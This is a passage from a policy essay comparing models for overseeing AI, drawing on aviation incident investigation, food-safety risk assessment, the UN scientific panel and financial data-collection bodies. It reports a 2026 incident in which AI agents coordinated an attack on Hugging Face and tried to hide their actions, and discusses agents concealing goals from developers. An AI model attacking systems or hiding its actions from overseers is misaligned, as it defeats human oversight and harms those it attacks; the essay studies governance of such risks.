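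The Board's final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations. Some needed action from Congress or the Army as well as the FAA. According to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*, the Senate passed one bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one in April 2026, but neither chamber then accepted the other's version. The Board had told House leaders in February that their bill fell short of its recommendations. In her July *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026), Homendy complained of the lack of progress six months after the report. Scripps News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported on 7 December that lawmakers had announced a bill to equip all military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace with systems that help pilots locate nearby traffic.

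The government acted much faster on another danger at the same airport. On 7 March 2025, less than six weeks after the collision, the Board issued two urgent recommendations about a helicopter route that passed too close to aircraft using one runway. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. Restricting helicopters on one route is far cheaper than fitting receivers to aircraft across the country, and the crash was still in the news.

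An NTSB with rule-making power could have required the receivers years earlier. But it would have had to weigh their cost against other safety measures, as the FAA does, and it would sometimes have decided wrongly. After the next crash, the Board's investigators would have been examining its own rules. Congress accepted slower action so that the investigator would have no such decisions to defend, and in this case 67 people may have died because of the delay.

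### How well the model fits AI

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that incident reporting needs operators, regulators and investigators to be separate, as they are in aviation. Otherwise, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who would improve reporting under the EU's AI Act by separating it from liability and creating independent investigators. The paper also cautions that none of the historical models for governing AI, including aviation, is a complete template.

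Confidentiality would be harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. With the name removed, a pilot's report could have come from any of many thousands of airline pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Removing the names from an account of the Hugging Face hack would not have concealed for long that the agents were OpenAI's. A reporting body could protect companies' identities by publishing only general patterns, but other developers would then lack the details they needed to check their own models.

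Reports about applications would be easier to anonymize. Thousands of nurses, bank clerks and engineers use products built on the same few models, so a nurse who noticed a wrong drug dose could describe it without revealing the hospital, much as a pilot describes a confusing chart. The ASRS model therefore suits AI applications better than it suits research inside a frontier developer, where the most worrying incidents of 2026 took place.

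Most pilots who report to NASA hold a licence that the FAA can suspend, so immunity is valuable to them. AI researchers need no licence, and an engineer who reports a dangerous test is more likely to fear losing a job or breaking a confidentiality agreement. A regulator's promise of immunity would not help with either. The company might fear fines and lawsuits, but giving a large company immunity is a bigger concession than forgiving one pilot's mistake.

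AI accidents are also harder to see than plane crashes. A crashed airliner is impossible to hide, and its wreckage and recorders usually survive for investigators to study. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, it did not know which AI model had carried it out. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026). If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the public would have depended on OpenAI to notice and disclose it. A model that deceives its developer without harming anybody else leaves evidence only in the developer's logs.

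An AI investigator would therefore depend on near misses much more than the NTSB does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries partly on whether official reporting explicitly covers near misses and other precursors of major risks. Existing public databases are a poor substitute for such reporting. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two that together held about 1,560 entries in May 2024. Anyone could submit an incident to either, but neither offered an incentive to do so. *From Incidents to Insights* adds that such databases cover many industries and have no investigators like those in aviation.

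Even with full access, an investigator might struggle to establish the cause of an AI incident. In 2025 the NTSB's laboratories completed 210 reports on materials and read data from 529 recorders and other devices, using methods that engineers have refined over decades. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent". One researcher, Mylius, has used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, but this is far less conclusive than finding that four bolts were missing.

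Commercial secrecy would limit what an investigator of AI incidents could publish. The NTSB named Boeing and described in detail how its staff had failed to record that the panel had been opened. A comparable account of an AI incident might reveal training methods to competitors or show attackers how to repeat the incident. The investigator, not the developer, would need to decide what to leave out.

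### Proposals for AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited ASRS as an example of confidential reporting that encourages people to come forward. Three months later, California passed a law that required developers to report serious incidents but did not adopt aviation's restriction on using the reports against those who file them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal system for AI incidents. It considers the existing databases suitable for holding companies publicly accountable, but too limited and unreliable for government use.

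Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would require reports, but they have paid less attention to who should receive them. In July 2026 the payments news site PYMNTS described a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department had restricted two of Anthropic's models weeks earlier. Developers would have good reason to distrust it, as pilots distrusted the FAA in 1975, unless the law kept their reports away from the officials who control exports. Another proposal would put incident reporting in a separate bill, partly in the hope that it would advance faster.

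The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as a narrower version of the Trahan and Obernolte draft that combines incident reports and independent audits with an emergency authority. As with California's proposed shutdown power, much would depend on whether the officials who read the reports could also use that authority.

In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, proposed an investigator modelled on the NTSB. They argued in The Guardian that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) had reported the findings of two investigations in August. One, by METR, found that hundreds of agents had coordinated and tried to hide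 what they were doing. But as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

The proposed investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could open a case only after a clearly defined trigger and could investigate only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once. These limits would make the plan easier for developers to accept, but the investigator could not examine a company whose practices seemed dangerous if they had not yet caused an incident.

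Lawmakers introduced a more modest bill in November, during a series of technology outages, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. They also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents.

A serious objection to any investigator of this kind is that it would be too slow. The NTSB took a year to finish its report on the Washington collision and nearly 18 months for the one on the Alaska Airlines panel. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a late report is still useful. AI developers may replace a model within months, so a report published after a year could describe a system nobody uses anymore. An AI investigator would need to rely heavily on urgent interim recommendations, like those the NTSB issued within six weeks of the collision, and somebody would need a duty to answer them just as quickly.

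Aviation's use restriction could also weaken enforcement more for AI developers than it does for pilots. The FAA can enforce its rules without a pilot's report to NASA because it has radar data, inspectors and other witnesses. An AI regulator might have no evidence about an internal incident except the developer's report. If the law barred the regulator from using that report, a restriction meant to encourage candour could protect the developer from any penalty. A legislature could avoid this by protecting the report while giving the regulator a separate power to demand the underlying logs.

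## Food safety and climate science: assessment kept apart from decisions

Unlike accident investigators, who start from a crash, officials who regulate pesticides and food additives usually have to act before anyone can identify a victim. They rely on animal tests and estimates of how much people will eat. Most warnings about frontier models also concern harm that has not happened yet. Since the early 1980s, governments have argued about whether the scientists who estimate such risks should work in the same institution as the officials who act on the estimates.

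*Risk assessment* means estimating what could happen and how likely it is, while *risk management* means deciding what to do about it. A toxicologist might estimate that traces of a weedkiller in bread would cause one extra cancer per million people. Whether farmers may keep using it also depends on what the alternatives cost, who would bear the risk and who would benefit, which are questions outside toxicology.

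The US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, divides risk assessment into up to four steps. The last column of the table, which is not from the book, extends these steps to AI.

| Step | For a chemical | For a model's cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Does it cause cancer? | Can it carry out an attack? |
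| Dose-response assessment | How does the risk rise with the dose? | How does success rise with more attempts or a more skilled user? |
| Exposure assessment | How much of it do people take in? | Who can use the model, and which systems are vulnerable? |
| Risk characterisation | How many cancers should we expect, and how sure are we? | How much disruption should we expect, and how sure are we? |

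In British banking, AISI's tests provided only part of the risk assessment. The Bank of England did much of the rest, and it also handled the risk management. A central body that tests models can rarely complete an assessment alone, because exposure depends on the sector.

### Why the Red Book left assessors inside the regulators

Congress asked for the study after disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances had damaged confidence in the regulators' science. A trade group, the American Industrial Health Council, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 638, proposed moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies. The committee that considered the idea had 14 members, including academics, a lawyer, a chemical company's scientist and a car workers' union official.

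The committee's first recommendation was that agencies maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and choosing what to do about them. *Recommendations*, the fourth chapter of the National Academies' book, explains that if the cost of a ban even appears to have influenced how an agency's scientists read the evidence, people may stop trusting both the assessment and the decision.

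But the committee concluded that moving assessment to a separate organisation was "not appropriate". Its main reason was that the science was sparse and uncertain, and a new institution would not produce better data. It also suspected that many critics of the assessments really objected to the regulations that followed, and would still object whoever did the science.

Separation would also create practical problems. Assessors need to know which measures a regulator is considering so that they can estimate people's exposure under each one. Regulators need to talk to the assessors to understand how weak some of the evidence is. An outside body would have less reason to deliver its reports when the regulators needed them, and the reorganisation would disrupt work already under way.

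The committee also looked for evidence that separation worked. It compared arrangements in four federal agencies and found "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another". This does not show that structure makes no difference. The committee admitted that the agencies were hard to compare. The National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment* also reports that most had made little effort to keep a sharp organisational separation, so the committee probably had few strictly separated assessors to study.

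The committee proposed new procedures rather than a new institution. An agency would publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate a substance, and independent scientists would review the assessment. The agency could reject their criticism, but should discuss any important points when it proposed a rule. In an emergency, it could act first and send its assessment for review promptly afterwards. When several agencies had an interest in the same hazard, they would prepare one joint assessment. A joint assessment would also suit a general-purpose AI model that hospitals, banks and schools all use.

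The argument about sparse knowledge applies well to AI. Moving AISI out of its department would not make its tests better at predicting what a model will do in the world. The argument about disruption applies less well, because American chemical regulators already had toxicologists, while few sector regulators have staff who can test a frontier model. The committee's concern also differed from the FAA's. The committee worried that officials would distort the evidence they had, whereas the FAA handed its incident reports to NASA because it feared pilots would not report to the FAA itself.

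### The European Union chooses a separate assessor

The European Union made the opposite choice after the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, British ministers announced that people had probably caught a form of the disease. The same British ministry had been responsible for both food safety and supporting farmers. In 1997, a European Parliament inquiry accused the European Commission of putting the beef market before public health.

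Regulation 178/2002 created the European Food Safety Authority to assess risks. The Commission, the Parliament or a member state can ask for its opinion, and the Authority can also start work on its own initiative. It publishes its opinions, including those of dissenting experts. It cannot approve or ban anything. Article 6 requires the officials who make those decisions to take the Authority's opinions into account. The article also lets them consider "other factors legitimate to the matter" and the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures while the science remains uncertain.

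The manufacturer of a pesticide ingredient submits its studies, and one or more member states draft an assessment. The Authority organises a review by experts from across the EU and publishes its conclusion. The Commission must then propose a decision within a fixed period, and the member states vote on it. If there is no qualified majority for or against the proposal, which requires 55 percent of the states representing 65 percent of the EU's population, they vote again in an appeal committee. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission may decide alone.

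Manufacturers cannot get approval if they withhold the required studies, so the Authority gets its evidence without threatening fines. AI developers generally need no approval to release a model, so they have no comparable reason to cooperate with an assessor.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, has tested this system more severely than any other chemical. The EU first approved it in 2002 and was already reviewing whether to renew that approval when the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, published a classification that contradicted the European assessors.

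| Date | Assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | IARC: "probably carcinogenic to humans" | |
| November 2015 | Food Safety Authority: unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard | |
| June 2016 | | No qualified majority; the Commission extends the approval for up to 18 months |
| March 2017 | European Chemicals Agency: the evidence does not justify classifying it as a carcinogen | |
| November 2017 | | 18 states for, 9 against, 1 abstaining: renewal for five years |
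| May 2022 | Chemicals Agency reaches the same conclusion again | |
| December 2022 | | The Commission extends the approval for a year while the Authority finishes its review |
| July 2023 | Food Safety Authority: no "critical areas of concern", but several gaps in the data | |
| October and November 2023 | | No qualified majority for or against; the Commission renews for ten years |

IARC and the Authority disagreed partly because IARC studies hazard and the Authority studies risk. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, and does not estimate how many people will get cancer from their food. But the Authority also disagreed with IARC about the hazard.

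IARC and the Authority had also examined different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies, and included research on commercial weedkillers, which contain chemicals besides glyphosate. The Authority assessed glyphosate itself and also used manufacturers' unpublished studies. The same animal experiments could also be interpreted differently. Scientists who defended IARC relied on statistical tests of whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. The European assessors gave more weight to whether each dosed group differed from the undosed animals, and to how often such tumours had appeared in untreated animals in earlier experiments.

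Keeping the assessment separate from the decision protected it from the politics of the vote. Germany abstained on 9 November 2017 but voted for renewal 18 days later, when its agriculture minister overrode the environment minister's objections, and its change helped produce the majority. The science had not changed in between, and because the Authority had no vote, Germany's reversal was clearly a government decision rather than a new scientific finding. More than a million people signed a petition for a ban that year, but the Authority did not have to weigh their demand against the interests of farmers.

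The Authority was independent of politicians but still relied on the manufacturers' evidence. In 2019 a study for members of the European Parliament found that Germany's risk assessment institute, which had drafted the 2015 assessment, had copied long passages from the manufacturers' application. The institute replied that it had checked the passages and agreed with them. The same year, an EU court ruled that the Authority had been wrong to withhold parts of the unpublished studies.

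The EU responded with rules on evidence and left the institutions as they were. Since March 2021 the Authority has had to publish the studies that companies submit, apart from confidential details. Before work begins on a study they commission, companies must also notify the Authority, which makes it harder to run several studies and submit only the favourable ones. A similar rule would be useful for AI developers' own safety tests.

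Separating assessment from decisions also did not make anyone take responsibility for the decision. In 2023 enough governments abstained or voted against renewing the EU's approval of glyphosate to deny the proposal the required majority. The Commission then renewed the approval alone, citing the European Food Safety Authority's conclusion, and governments that had abstained could tell their voters that the Commission had made the choice. The Authority had identified no "critical areas of concern", but it had found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. The Commission attached conditions to the renewal, including a ban on spraying crops to dry them before harvest.

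IARC had no regulatory power, but its classification of glyphosate had legal consequences. California law requires the state to list substances that IARC identifies as causing cancer, so the state added glyphosate in 2017. Federal courts later blocked the warning labels that the listing would have required. If a legislature writes an assessor's findings into law, the assessor can come close to regulating in practice without seeking any power.

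### The values inside an assessment

The division between assessment and management has a philosophical problem. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

Suppose testers have to decide whether to report that a model is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *M* the harm from missing a real danger, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. If they report the danger, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F*. If they stay silent, it is *pM*. Reporting is therefore better when

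*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is as bad as a false alarm, a team should report a danger when *p*, the probability that it is real, is above 50 percent. If a missed danger is nine times worse, the team should report it when *p* is above 10 percent. A team that is 30 percent sure would stay silent in the first case and raise the alarm in the second, on the same evidence. The team cannot determine by experiment how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

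Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability, in this case 30 percent, and leave the threshold to whoever makes the decision. A monitoring body should follow this advice and publish more than a "pass" or "fail". Reporting a probability still involves some value judgements, because the testers had to choose data and methods to arrive at 30 percent.

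Toxicologists face this problem when they estimate the effects of small doses. A chemical might give tumours to an extra 10 percent of animals at a dose of 100 units, while people take in 0.1 units. If risk is proportional to dose, the chemical will give cancer to one person in 10,000, or 6,000 people in a country of 60 million, but it may give cancer to nobody if doses below some threshold are harmless. The animal experiment often cannot show which model is right, so an assessor who chooses the proportional one is partly choosing to be cautious.

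AI testers make similar choices when they decide how many times to let a model attempt a task. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of succeeding at a cyberattack on each independent attempt. Testers who give it ten attempts have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, compared with about 13 percent if they give it 100. An attacker might be able to try thousands of times. More attempts take more time and computing power, so testers who stop at ten have in effect decided how much a missed danger matters.

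The National Research Council recognised this in 1983 and called such choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the economic and political choices involved in risk management. According to the National Academies chapter, nobody can make an assessment "completely free of policy considerations". The council's committee proposed that agencies state these choices in advance in guidelines, for example which mathematical model to use for low doses. Assessors could depart from a flexible guideline if they gave scientific reasons. Companies and the public could dispute a guideline before anyone knew which product it would affect.

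This reply is partly persuasive. Values still enter the assessment, but it is harder for an official to change them quietly to suit a particular company. This works only if someone with the authority to set those values does so. In its 2023 review of glyphosate, the Food Safety Authority could draw no firm conclusion about biodiversity, partly because no one had agreed on specific goals for what to protect, a problem that more data alone would not have solved.

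For AI, ministers or legislators would need to decide which harms matter most and how cautious testers should be, while the testers would choose the methods and publish the raw success rates. The British MPs who listed the gaps in AI law included the lack of a definition of acceptable harm. Until someone defines it, AISI's staff have to make some of these judgements themselves, even if a statute strictly separates them from a regulator.

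### A UN panel that may inform but not prescribe

The United Nations has created an assessor for AI that is separate from every regulator. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel is to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can also issue shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's scope and gives it no power to demand information from developers, so the panel depends on what developers and others publish or choose to share.

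The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Secretary-General recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to a UN account of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel and said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, but the objection matters because the United States is home to most of the leading developers.

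The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first output, a preliminary report, on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The report described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make decisions about AI but may be too late to act by the time they have it. It found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence of how well they worked. The report represents a broad consensus, and the panel did not expect every member to endorse every point.

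The panel found it hard to inform without prescribing. In the preliminary report, the panel calls platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describes one based at the United Nations as a promising option. This is advice, though mild, about which institutions the world should have, and it comes from a body that the UN created.

Even a definition can carry a political judgement. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's report defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, and fears that governments will copy the definition into policies that overlook those people's responsibility. The report does say elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of some harms. But the criticism fits the wider objection about values, because the panel had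 to define AI somehow and no definition was obviously neutral.

In its first brief, in September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

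The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable. This approach handles the problem Rudner identified well, because a government can see that the evidence is incomplete and decide for itself how cautious to be. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes a second brief, on the expertise, data and institutions that countries need to benefit from AI. According to that brief, countries did not have to develop their own frontier models to benefit.

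Doubts about the panel's independence mostly concern industry and its funders. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, who previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the panel was close to donors who had financed companies it assessed.

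The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms. It does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, nor does it require members to stay out of work that affects their employers. The Red Book proposed stricter rules for scientific reviewers, barring them from reviewing a substance in which they or their employers had a substantial interest. The AI Act's rules are stricter still, requiring the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of every AI developer.

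### The comparison with the climate panel

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that both supporters and critics have called the UN panel an "IPCC for AI". Like the UN panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) synthesises published research and does not tell governments what to do, but governments are much more closely involved in its work. They help define the questions, comment on drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line in a meeting with the scientists who wrote it.

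| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to it | Governments, which rely on scientists to write the reports | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The experts |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year |
| Where governments discuss the findings | Negotiations under a climate treaty | An annual dialogue of up to two days |

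Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings later, because its own delegates agreed to the wording. But approval takes time, and governments sometimes remove content. In 2014 they removed charts from one IPCC summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income. The scientists kept control of the full report, where the charts remained, but most ministers read only the summary.

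The AI panel could not have assessed the July attack by September if nearly 200 governments had needed to approve each sentence. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the panel's faster thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and that the UN resolution did not specify how the panel should write its rules of procedure. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

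The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested, as a compromise, that an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. The footnotes would have let objectors record their disagreement without weakening the scientists' text, and would have shown readers which findings were politically disputed. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea, so governments can ignore a finding they dislike.

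### What it means to have no regulator to report to

When the Food Safety Authority publishes a conclusion on a pesticide, the Commission has to propose a decision. Neither the IPCC nor the AI panel has a corresponding regulator. The IPCC's reports do feed into treaty negotiations, and the governments in those negotiations asked for its influential 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The AI panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can discuss it but cannot make rules. The co-chairs of each dialogue write a summary, and the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also try to find common ground among governments on priorities for international governance.

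No company will lose a licence because of the panel's next brief, so developers have less reason to fight over each sentence than the makers of glyphosate did. The panel can also study AI as a whole, without waiting for a regulator to ask about a particular product. Its reports may be the best independent assessment available to countries without an institute like AISI.

But no one has a duty to respond to the UN panel's findings. If the panel found that a popular model helped people make weapons, no official would have to test that model, restrict it or explain why not. The panel also has no regular user with specific questions. The Red Book describes having one as an advantage of keeping assessors close to regulators. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 about measurement bodies whose findings no decision-maker needed, and the panel could become one unless national regulators decide to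 use its work.

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), law professor Kevin Frazier argued for an international body of this kind a year before the UN created one. He said governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it, and proposed a "research-regulation cycle" in which researchers would study the risks and turn their findings into recommendations, regulators would act on them, and new rules would fund research into the remaining questions. Good risk research needs money, expertise and independence, and Frazier thought an international body could secure all three better than a single country could.

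Frazier compared CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the IPCC as models for AI. CERN brings researchers and expensive equipment together in one place. It came out of unusual historical conditions, and Frazier doubted that anyone could repeat it for AI. A body like the IPCC would need fewer resources and would suit a field whose researchers are scattered around the world.

Frazier argues for pooling resources because AI research needs scarce data and computing power. But a body like the IPCC would mostly summarise other people's experiments, and it cannot summarise research that nobody has done. An international panel would therefore still need institutes such as AISI to test the models, and developers willing to allow the tests.

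Frazier's main example of the cycle is car safety, where experts study accident reports, design crash tests and publish the results, and regulators update their standards. Two American organisations run these tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also writes the safety standards, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has no regulatory power. The example supports doing research before making rules, but it does not show that researchers and regulators must work for different institutions.

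Waiting for research can also leave people exposed to harm, as the car example shows. Frazier notes that for decades people discovered the dangers of cars mostly through accidents, and would have preferred research to begin before the first mass-produced models. For AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has warned that conclusive evidence may come too late. Regulators who accept this would have to make some rules while the research is still under way and revise them as findings arrive.

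The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly may then reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which begins that September. The Assembly could give governments a formal way to respond to the panel's findings without letting them edit the text.

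## Financial stability monitoring: information powers without conduct powers

The UN panel cannot demand information from developers, and nobody has to respond to its findings. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments have created bodies in finance that can demand information, require a response to their findings, or both. The US Office of Financial Research can compel financial companies to hand over data but cannot tell them how to behave. The European Systemic Risk Board has little power to compel data, but the authorities that receive its recommendations must act on them or explain why not. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which used AISI's tests in its 2026 work on AI, can also give regulators orders.

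### An office that can demand data

Congress created the Office of Financial Research in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that senior officials learned during the financial crisis how little they knew about the financial system, especially outside the highly regulated banks. The office is part of the Treasury and mainly serves the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together federal and state financial regulators. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council.

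Title 12 of the U.S. Code gives the office two ways to obtain data. The office can require reports from any financial company to assess whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens the country's financial stability. It must first coordinate with the company's regulator and, whenever possible, use data the regulator already holds. The office's director can also issue a subpoena after finding in writing that the office needs the data and has coordinated with the regulator. If the company still refuses, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. The office therefore does not need to impose fines itself. Needing to do so was one of the difficulties with giving AISI an information power.

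The office can make binding rules, but only about data. It could require securities dealers to report, in a set format, how much hedge funds borrow from them, but it could not cap the borrowing. If a regulator on the Council fails to apply the office's rules on formats within three years, the office can apply them directly to the firms that regulator oversees.

The office can share the data it collects with the Council, its member agencies and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Recipients must keep the data at least as secure as the office does, and need the Council's permission to pass it on. Staff who have seen confidential business data generally cannot work for a financial company for a year afterwards.

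These rules protect companies' secrets from competitors and the public, but not from regulators. Under the U.S. Code, the office must give Council members the data they need for their regulatory work, and the Code's provisions on the office contain no use restriction like the one that keeps NASA's reports out of FAA enforcement. A dealer might well prefer such a restriction, but it has to report its trades either way, so the office depends less on candour than NASA does.

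The office can also investigate market failures and make recommendations to the Council, which has no specific duty to answer them. But if the Council recommends stricter standards to a regulator under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the regulator must adopt them or similar ones, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not.

### A blind spot in the repo market

The office's best-documented success concerns repurchase agreements, or repos. A hedge fund that needs cash sells a bond to a dealer and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a short-term loan secured by the bond. The dealer may protect itself by lending less than the bond is worth, a reduction called a "haircut".

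Many repos pass through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and guarantees the trade, or through a bank that holds the bonds for both. Regulators could see these trades, but they had no trade-by-trade data on repos that two firms arranged directly with each other, which is how hedge funds did much of their borrowing. The Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024) illustrates the danger with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998. The fund had repo trades with 75 firms, but nobody was adding up its loans, and many of those firms reportedly did not know how much it owed in total.

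The Council asked for a permanent collection of repo data in 2016. The office started with cleared repos in 2019, but direct trades remained hard to see during the market stress of September 2019 and March 2020. It ran a pilot in 2022, proposed a rule in January 2023 and received more than 30 comment letters. The final rule of May 2024 covered firms with more than $10 billion of outstanding borrowing through direct trades. The office expected about 40 firms to report at first and to account for over 90 percent of the volume.

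Each firm sends one file a day. The Office of Financial Research's *NCCBR Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 32 items in the file for every trade, including the lender, borrower, dates, amount and interest rate. Dealers began reporting in December 2024. The Office moved one of the later deadlines from April to the end of June 2025, and the collection was complete in July, nine years after the Council's request.

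The Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) put the whole market at about $12.6 trillion a day, some $700 billion more than earlier estimates. Direct trades made up $5.0 trillion of that. A Risk.net article on these trades was headlined *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*, which is fair when compared with the office's estimate of $2.3 trillion for the end of 2021. The new data filled a real gap, but they did not reveal trillions of dollars of unsuspected American borrowing, because Brookings had already cited a Federal Reserve estimate of $4.6 trillion and most of the repos that firms first reported in July 2025 were in foreign currencies.

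The detailed data were at least as useful as the total. Regulators worried that dealers were lending with no haircut, which leaves them exposed if a bond loses value. The Office of Financial Research's *Are Zero-Haircut Repos as Common as Advertised?* (2025) found that about half of these trades were between companies in the same group. Without them, the share of repos with no haircut fell to 42 percent, lower than earlier work had suggested, though for hedge funds it was still 65 percent. The new data therefore reduced the general concern but gave regulators firmer evidence for their concern about hedge funds.

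The office could not make dealers demand larger haircuts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a member of the Council, had already decided in December 2023 to require central clearing for many repos backed by government bonds. The Office of Financial Research's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the cleared share of the trades the SEC was targeting rose from about 55 percent in July 2025 to 72 percent at the end of the year, then fell back to about 62 percent. The largest banks accounted for the fall. Regulators use those banks' year-end figures to set an extra capital requirement, which clearing reduces, so some banks may have cleared more trades in December mainly to lower that requirement. The SEC can use this finding when it enforces its rule, without the office having to accuse any bank.

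### An information power without enough staff

Much of the law seems designed to protect the office from pressure. The director serves a six-year term, cannot head a regulator at the same time, and can testify to Congress without first showing the testimony to any other official. Large financial companies pay for the office through fees, so its funding does not depend on an annual vote in Congress.

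None of this prevented deep cuts in both of President Trump's terms. American Banker's *Pink slips coming for major portion of Dodd-Frank agency staff* reported on preparations for the first round. The figures below come from the Treasury Department's *Budget in Brief* and the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Report and Plan FY 2021* and *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*.

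| Fiscal year | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 219 | $89.2 million |
| 2019 | 105 | $59.9 million |
| 2024 | 162 | $119.1 million |
| 2025 | 189 | $100.5 million |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | $85.5 million |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | $62.0 million |

The 2026 spending figure understates the latest cut because it includes about $23.5 million in one-time costs such as severance pay. The Office of Financial Research planned to end up with 70 employees of its own and two lawyers from elsewhere in the Treasury.

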